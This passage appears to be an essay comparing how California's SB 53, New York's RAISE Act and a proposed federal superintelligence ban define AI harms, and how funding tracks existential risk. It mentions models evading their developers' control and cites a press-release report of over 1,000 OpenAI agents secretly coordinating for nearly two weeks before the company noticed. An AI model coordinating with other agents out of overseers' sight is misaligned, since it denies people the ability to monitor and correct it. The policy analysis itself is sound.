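Legislators have to specify which harms a law is meant to prevent, so their definitions show which harms they were willing to put to a vote. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both define those harms by deaths, injuries and dollar damage. The table gives the RAISE Act's threshold as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, before amendments brought the law closer to California's.

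| Measure | What it covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | One incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | Harm through weapons of mass destruction, or through a model's own conduct that would be a crime if a person did it | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
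| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | No number of deaths or dollars |

A disaster that killed everyone would be about 160 million times as deadly as one that killed 50 people, but both simply exceed California's threshold. Neither state's definition mentions future generations, and both could keep the same wording if humanity were certain to die out in 2200. Legislators who feared extinction might still have chosen a low threshold to catch dangerous systems early, because nobody can enforce a law after everyone is dead.

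The proposed federal ban is the only one of the three with a definition that refers to humanity as a whole. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system counts as superintelligent if it either could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", or matches people across a broad range of tasks, whether or not it is dangerous. The bill would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

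The sponsors' reasons are mostly about the present. In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Casar speaks of the security, freedom and lives of Americans. It warns that AI-designed bioweapons might kill tens of millions of people, and describes over 1,000 OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated for nearly two weeks before the company noticed. Sanders does mention "the future of humanity", but his complaint is that a handful of rich men are deciding it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a global pandemic, disasters that humanity survived. The subheading of Sanders' article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* lists jobs, equality, connection and democracy before "maybe the human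 race".

Some industry supporters of Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence speak of existential risk. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome on the present path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Cappelletti (2026) also reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

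The ban also conflicts with the argument from astronomical value, because as written it would be permanent, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence is one of the main routes to the best futures. A longtermist could still support it to buy time, since a later Congress could repeal it. Scholz himself called a ban a good change only "for the foreseeable future". Someone who wanted humanity to stay roughly as it is could support the ban without planning for its repeal.

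The main motive in President Donald Trump's speech to the United Nations was national advantage, which depends on neither the number of future people nor the fear that AI will kill those alive today. Roll Call quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he opposes what he calls a globalist scheme to control AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

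### AI compared with other dangers

Spending and staffing are better evidence of priorities than stated reasons, which are easier to fake. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other risks have only tens of people working on them. A thousand is a lot for a field this young, but more AI company employees than that signed the July letter asking for a slower pace. Coefficient Giving's $336 million for AI safety averages about $42 million a year over eight years.

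80,000 Hours estimates that climate change receives over ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics, although Ord thought such pandemics about 33 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. On his estimates, climate change therefore gets over 300 times as much investment per unit of existential risk. Governments and investors clearly aren't allocating money in proportion to existential risk, and they have good reasons not to. Much climate spending goes to power stations and flood defences that people would want anyway, and warming is already doing measurable harm.

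By contrast, a major donor was withdrawing from work on nuclear war in 2024, just as Ord raised his estimate of the danger. Neither astronomical future value nor concern for people alive today easily explains the withdrawal, since a large nuclear war could kill billions of those people.
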